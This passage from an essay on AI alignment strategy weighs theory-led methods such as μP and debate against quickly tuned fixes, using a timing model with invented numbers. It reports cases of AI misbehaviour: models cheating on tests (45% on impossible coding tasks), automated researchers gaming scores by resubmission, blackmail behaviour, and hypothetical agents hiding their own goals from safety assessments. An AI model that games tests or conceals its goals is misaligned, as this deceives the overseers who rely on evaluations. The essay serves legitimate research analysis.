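A single neuron that adds up *n* inputs, each of size about 1, shows the main idea. At each step, common training algorithms change every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the network. If these changes all push the neuron's output in the same direction, the output moves by about *n* times the learning rate. With 256 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, it moves by about 0.26. With 8,192 inputs it would move by about 8.2, enough to wreck training. Dividing the learning rate by 32, the ratio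 of 8,192 to 256, brings the movement back to 0.26.

The full theory applies this reasoning to every layer. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) lists the theory's three conditions. As the network gets wider, its activations must start at a stable size, its outputs must stay at a stable size during training, and its features must keep changing by a stable amount. The rules follow from these conditions. For example, *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) explains that the learning rate should be inversely proportional to width for weight matrices but stay the same for parameter vectors.

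An engineer can therefore tune a small network and use the converted settings on a large one without retuning. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) tested this and found that it worked well with μP, but poorly with the usual parametrization once the hidden layers were wider than 256.

The theory behind μP is less complete than its success suggests. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* describes the transfer as guaranteed, but according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof appeared only in 2026 and covers networks made entirely of linear layers, which are simpler than any language model. For language models, μP is therefore supported by a derivation and good experimental evidence, but not by a formal proof.

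*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious problem. The neuron example assumes that all the changes push the output in the same direction. In the paper's large experiments, μP's assumptions of this kind held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, did more than μP to keep updates stable across widths. So even μP apparently works partly for a reason other than its stated one.

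In practice, an engineer who copied μP's learning rates but used an unsuitable form of weight decay could lose the benefit. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

μP's original rules were for changes in width, and other changes need more work. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) explains that adding layers is harder to handle because it changes how signals build up along the network. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) used μP to carry a learning rate from a small network to larger ones, but not for regularization settings, which generally don't transfer this way. μP is useful partly because its derivation is explicit enough for people to work out where to expect such limits.

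### When an account deserves trust

A wrong explanation of why a method works is most dangerous when it leads people to skip a measurement. PPO's clipping doesn't actually limit every probability to a change of 20%, but a developer who thinks it does might conclude that a model can't change much in one round of training, and so not test it again between rounds. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes that DPO always makes preferred answers more likely may see no need to check refusal rates after training on refusals. The training loss would look fine even if refusals had become less likely, so the failure could go unnoticed until somebody ran a separate safety test.

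Researchers can correct the explanation of a method and still use the method. PPO and batch normalization stayed in use for years after experiments undermined their explanations, because users could see their benefits each time they trained a model. Users of lie detectors and emergency measures don't get this regular feedback.

An explanation of those methods should predict their failures as well as their successes. Both explanations of batch normalization predicted faster training, so that result could not distinguish them, but the noise experiment could. Razin and colleagues' similarity score is more useful than a general warning about DPO because it identified the harmful data before training. It is also calculated from the model being trained, so a developer can recompute it for each new model instead of assuming the old result still applies.

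Alignment researchers could ask for the same kind of evidence. A method's designers would write down the conditions in which they expect it to fail, and other people would create those conditions in current models. They would also remove the supposed cause of the method's success while keeping everything else, as Engstrom and colleagues did with clipping. If the method still works without it, or fails where the theory predicted success, developers should treat it as a tuned method and retest it on every new model.

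## Whether slower validation cancels the advantage

A longer-lasting method is of little use if it arrives after the models it was meant for. Anthropic released a model with its data fix for blackmail behavior four months after Claude 4. It took eight years to get from the first theorem about debate to the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a mid-sized Gemini model, and that was still a trial on competition mathematics.

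These two cases exaggerate the difference. Debate had to wait for language models that could argue at all, and few people worked on it in the meantime. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that for most of its history, the field has done very little work, and only on a couple of approaches. But even a well-funded theory-led method takes more steps than a data fix.

### From an idea to a tested method

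A theory-led method needs a proof, evidence that real models meet the proof's assumptions, and a demonstration that the method helps at full scale. The proof usually comes first, but more proofs may follow. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* appeared in October 2026, two months after the Gemini experiment, so the experiment could not have tested the paper's protocol.

Checking the assumptions is a separate task. Debate's main assumption is that training works, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to all research on scalable oversight.

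Some of this checking has to wait for better models. According to Irving, current models can argue adversarially for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Experiments on today's models therefore provide little evidence about the long debates that the theorem describes.

A full-scale demonstration depends on the large AI companies. Kenton and colleagues leave larger training runs to future work, along with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically and effects on scheming, sycophancy or deception. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. Irving expects that a company adopting one of Resolution's algorithms would still have to tune it for its own training system, so a theory-led method may need weeks or months of ordinary tuning after the theory is done.

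A data fix needs no proof, and a company can test it on the next model it was going to train anyway. This is a large part of why such fixes are fast, though they can still fail at full scale. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searching for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The Claude agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

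In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They tested only one idea, and they suspect that they did not draw out Sonnet 4's own judgements well enough. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Finding a promising idea quickly therefore doesn't guarantee that it will soon be tested and ready to use.

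### Ten generations with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much delay a longer-lasting method can afford. All the numbers that go into it are invented. A developer releases ten generations of models, and a method covers a generation if it works on it. A tuned fix is ready for the first generation. Each time the models change, it keeps working with probability 0.7, and nobody repairs it once it fails. The average number of generations it covers is

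1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ = (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.2

A theory-led method keeps working with probability 0.95 but arrives *d* generations late. It covers

(1 − 0.95^(10−*d*)^) / (1 − 0.95)

generations on average. If it arrives six generations late, it is ready for the seventh and covers 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³, or about 3.7. If it arrives seven late, it covers 2.9, which is less than the tuned fix.

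Now suppose the developer repairs the tuned fix one generation after each failure, so that each failure lasts a single generation. If *p* is the probability that the fix works on one generation, the probability for the next is 0.7*p* + (1 − *p*), because a working fix survives with probability 0.7 and a broken one always works again after repair. The probability soon settles at about 77%, and over ten generations the fix works on an average of 7.9.

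| Method | Delay in generations | Generations covered out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fix, never repaired | 0 | 3.2 |
| Tuned fix, repaired after each failure | 0 | 7.9 |
| Theory-led method, never repaired | 0 | 8.0 |
| Theory-led method, never repaired | 1 | 7.4 |
| Theory-led method, never repaired | 6 | 3.7 |
| Theory-led method, never repaired | 7 | 2.9 |

If the developer repairs neither method, the theory-led method can be more than half the whole period late and still beat the tuned fix. If the developer repairs only the tuned fix, the theory-led method loses once it is one generation late. Repairing both would be fairer but makes little difference. The theory-led method then covers 8.6 generations if it is one generation late and 7.7 if it is two late, so it still wins with a delay of one generation but not with two.

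The model with the first data fix came four months after Claude 4. At that pace, six generations take two years and ten take a little over three. Ten generations would therefore take slightly longer than the two to three years in which Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is most likely to arrive. The eight years that debate has taken would be 24 generations. But a developer choosing between methods today should count only the time that a method still needs, so the years already spent on debate are no longer a reason to avoid it.

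The 0.95 survival probability matters more than the delay, but it has the least evidence behind it. It depends on the theory behind the method being true and on later models meeting the theory's conditions. If the theory is wrong, the method may be no more likely than the tuned fix to survive each change. At a probability of 0.7, a theory-led method that arrives six generations late covers only 2.5 generations, and any delay puts it behind the tuned fix.

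The developer can also use both methods. Using the unrepaired fix for the first six generations and then switching to the theory-led method covers about 6.7 generations, roughly twice as many as either covers alone. The two compete mainly for researchers and money, so delay is a stronger reason to keep tuned fixes than to avoid doing theory alongside them.

### Failures that nobody notices

The repaired fix does so well because the developer learns of every failure within one generation. When a failure goes unnoticed, nobody repairs the method, so it stays broken. The next table keeps the same invented numbers but changes how many failures people notice. A missed failure lasts until the tenth generation. Nobody repairs the theory-led method in any of these cases, which puts it at some disadvantage.

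| Share of the fix's failures that people notice | Generations the fix covers | Longest delay at which the theory-led method still covers more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9 | None |
| 80% | 6.6 | Two generations |
| Half | 5.0 | Four generations |
| None | 3.2 | Six generations |

If half the failures are silent, a theory-led method can arrive four generations late, or 16 months at the pace of the Claude example, and still cover more. So the case for theory depends heavily on the kind of failure. Blackmail is visible in a transcript, but the lies that a detector misses usually aren't. An emergency safeguard is close to the bottom row, since there may be no failure to notice until somebody needs it.

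Counting covered generations also leaves out what developers believe about their protection. If all failures are silent, developers using the tuned fix think they are protected for ten generations but are protected for only 3.2 on average, so they are wrong about 6.8. Developers using a theory-led method that arrives six generations late know they are unprotected for the first six, and after that they are wrong about only 0.3 generations on average. Developers who know they lack a safeguard can restrict what a model may do or watch it more closely, although they may decide this is too expensive.

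Better tests are an alternative to theory here. Raising the share of failures that people notice from half to 80% lifts the fix from 5.0 to 6.6 generations. A theory-led method would do better only if it arrived no more than two generations late. A developer with a limited budget might get more from new tests than from theoretical work, as long as someone can design a test for the failure. If no one can, the explanation behind a theory-led method at least gives the developer some assumptions to check.

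### How far AI can speed up the theory

AI systems could shorten the delay considerably. Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is betting on this and plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the research. It also aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs.

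Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check which. AI systems are best at tasks with such clear answers, and developers can train them further on the results. Researchers could propose definitions and conjectures while machines looked for proofs and counterexamples. In its founding statement, Resolution puts this as "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution also values having two different ways to catch false progress, since an idea has to pass both mathematical criticism and a test on real models.

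The evidence that AI can do the mathematics is now very strong. Resolution's founding statement cited the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which frontier models had recently helped disprove. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Resolution, the recent successes on such problems came from AI systems working on their own through many well-defined questions. If a safety guarantee depended on proving a precisely stated conjecture about debate, a shortage of people able to prove it would no longer be a good reason to expect years of delay.

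Mathematicians had already stated these problems exactly, but alignment theorists still have to decide what to prove. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers.

One of Irving's own plans shows why this matters. Companies now train models in a complicated cycle where a model helps produce the data for its own further training in possibly thousands of ways. Irving would like a mathematical model of this cycle that includes only pretraining and repeated training on self-generated text. It should reproduce emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait, such as a fondness for owls, from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Researchers could then use it to study which training algorithms preserve good behaviour.

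This simplified model may leave out reinforcement learning. Irving hopes that the cycle of self-generated data already captures enough of its effects. If that is wrong, a theorem about the simplified model could be valid but no help in understanding how companies train their systems. A proof checker would accept the theorem either way, so finding out whether the model captures enough takes experiments. Resolution says that even a formal proof about such a toy model would always leave room for another empirical test.

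Irving is also hopeful about the speed because few strong mathematicians have worked on alignment, so the right definitions may turn out to be fairly simple. In that case, Irving thinks progress on the theory of how fast reasoners use rules of thumb could take six months to a year. At four months per generation, that would be a delay of two or three generations instead of six, and a method that arrived three generations late would cover 6.0 in the invented example. But the hoped-for six months to a year is for the theory alone and doesn't include checking the assumptions on real models or tuning the result at full scale.

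### The judgements that remain

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a detailed argument that automation could go badly wrong. The paper describes a hypothetical chain of AI agents in which each generation helps to establish whether the next is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this assessment could be convincing but wrong even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

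Tasks can be divided into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because people's judgement about them is systematically flawed, and alignment research contains many of these. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model shows about the next real model.

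Combining results is another such task. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers that all suggest its successor is safe, but every paper depends on the same unproved view of how models acquire their character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each paper has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared view is wrong, and all ten papers miss the danger when it is, the chance is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. This can happen even if each paper describes its own uncertainty correctly.

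Bowkis and colleagues expect research errors made by AI agents to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name from which the tested model can recognize the test. Copies of the same model are likely to share the same blind spots. Some of the errors already look serious. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

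In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory. The error did no great harm in the meantime. But a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

A note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can first let it trade with a virtual account, then with a small real one, and finally let it try to raise the value of a company. Each test is riskier but more informative than the one before, and the developer can probably try again even after the last one. Alignment research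 has no equivalent of that last test, and the safe alternatives, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters.

These arguments weaken the claim that theory is easier to automate, because the checkable proof is only one step. People or machines must first choose the definitions, and afterwards decide what the theorem implies about a real system. But the arguments weaken the case for automated experiments at least as much, because interpreting an experiment is also imprecise. A proof's assumptions are at least explicit, which makes it easier to see when several results depend on the same one.

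Debate was supposed to help with this kind of judgement by splitting hard questions into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols do not deal well with evidence whose uncertainties are linked in complicated ways, and that experts will still disagree about some of the smaller questions. Until somebody solves these problems, theorists can't supply the tool that would make the automation of their own work trustworthy.

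Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests doing the work in a different order. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and sees more difficulty with conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Automated experimenters could first do a huge amount of work testing and improving oversight methods, which could then help people judge the conceptual research. This plan seems sensible, but it adds another delay for any theory that depends on new concepts.

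### Automated repair of visible failures

Automation also speeds up tuning, and the evidence for this is more direct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to repair, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and received its scores.

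Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, then they took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, so the agents could not succeed by exploiting a single test. The agents never saw the benchmark questions and were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. A further benchmark for each fault stayed hidden from them.

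Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The best methods also reduced almost all the faults in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of about six hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was the highest scorer out of roughly 150.

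In the test most relevant to ageing, Chen and colleagues ran the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked with, and the improvement held. This suggests that the methods were not specific to one small network. But model generations differ in more than size, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such a test is possible, since the effects of Anthropic's earlier data on Claude's principles survived some later reinforcement learning.

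In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best dataset from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

This result is impressive, and it concerns a production-grade model instead of a small open one. But it is weaker evidence that one generation can align the next, because the two models were almost equally capable. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the capability index the researchers used. The agent was also improving the same kind of audit score that produced the 65%, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten faults they measured.

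The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. In a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the study's check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as the best came from cheating.

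For measurable faults, this kind of search could remove the timing model's repair delay. A developer who could find and fix every failure before release would cover all ten generations, and no theory-led method could do better. The search loses this advantage if there is no good benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may not have one, and that some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each repair attempt would then take days instead of half an hour.

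The agents also depended on earlier research. Of the methods they proposed against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, which its inventors derived mathematically. In one comparison on sycophancy, leaving out the initial literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the researchers ran each version only once. Theory can therefore contribute to fast repairs by giving the agents better methods to tune, even when nobody relies on its guarantees.

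### After a serious incident

Companies may be willing to wait longer and pay more for safety after an AI system has caused serious harm, or when governments fear that one soon will. Irving describes a temporary pause of at least a few months, during which developers would move resources from capabilities to safety. They could then use algorithms that are 2 to 10 times slower.

Irving thinks the alignment algorithms that work may well be slower and more expensive than those that don't. If so, companies racing each other would tend to reject the ones that work even after successful tests, though modest government pressure could be enough to get them adopted. Debate might be one of these methods, because it uses computing power for criticism as well as for answers.

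Pausing releases while research continues also reduces the number of new generations that arrive before researchers finish their work. Suppose a theory-led method needs two more years and a new generation normally arrives every four months. Without a pause, the method is six generations late and covers 3.7 generations in the invented example. With a four-month pause, it is five late and covers 4.5. With a one-year pause, it covers 6.0. That is still less than the 7.9 a tuned fix covers when people always notice and repair its failures, but more than the 5.0 it covers when half its failures are silent.

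An incident, however, is a visible failure. Engineers would have records of what the system did and could start changing its training data the same day, perhaps using agents to test dozens of repairs within the week. People under pressure to restart a profitable system might accept the first repair that made the behaviour disappear from their tests. It would be unclear whether that repair had removed the cause, and they would have to decide quickly.

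Theory-led methods could compete during a pause of a few months only if most of the work was already done. That might be long enough for a company to tune and test a method at full scale, but probably not to choose definitions, prove a theorem and find out whether real models meet its assumptions. Organisations like Resolution can do much of that earlier work without a large training run, and before any company wants the result.
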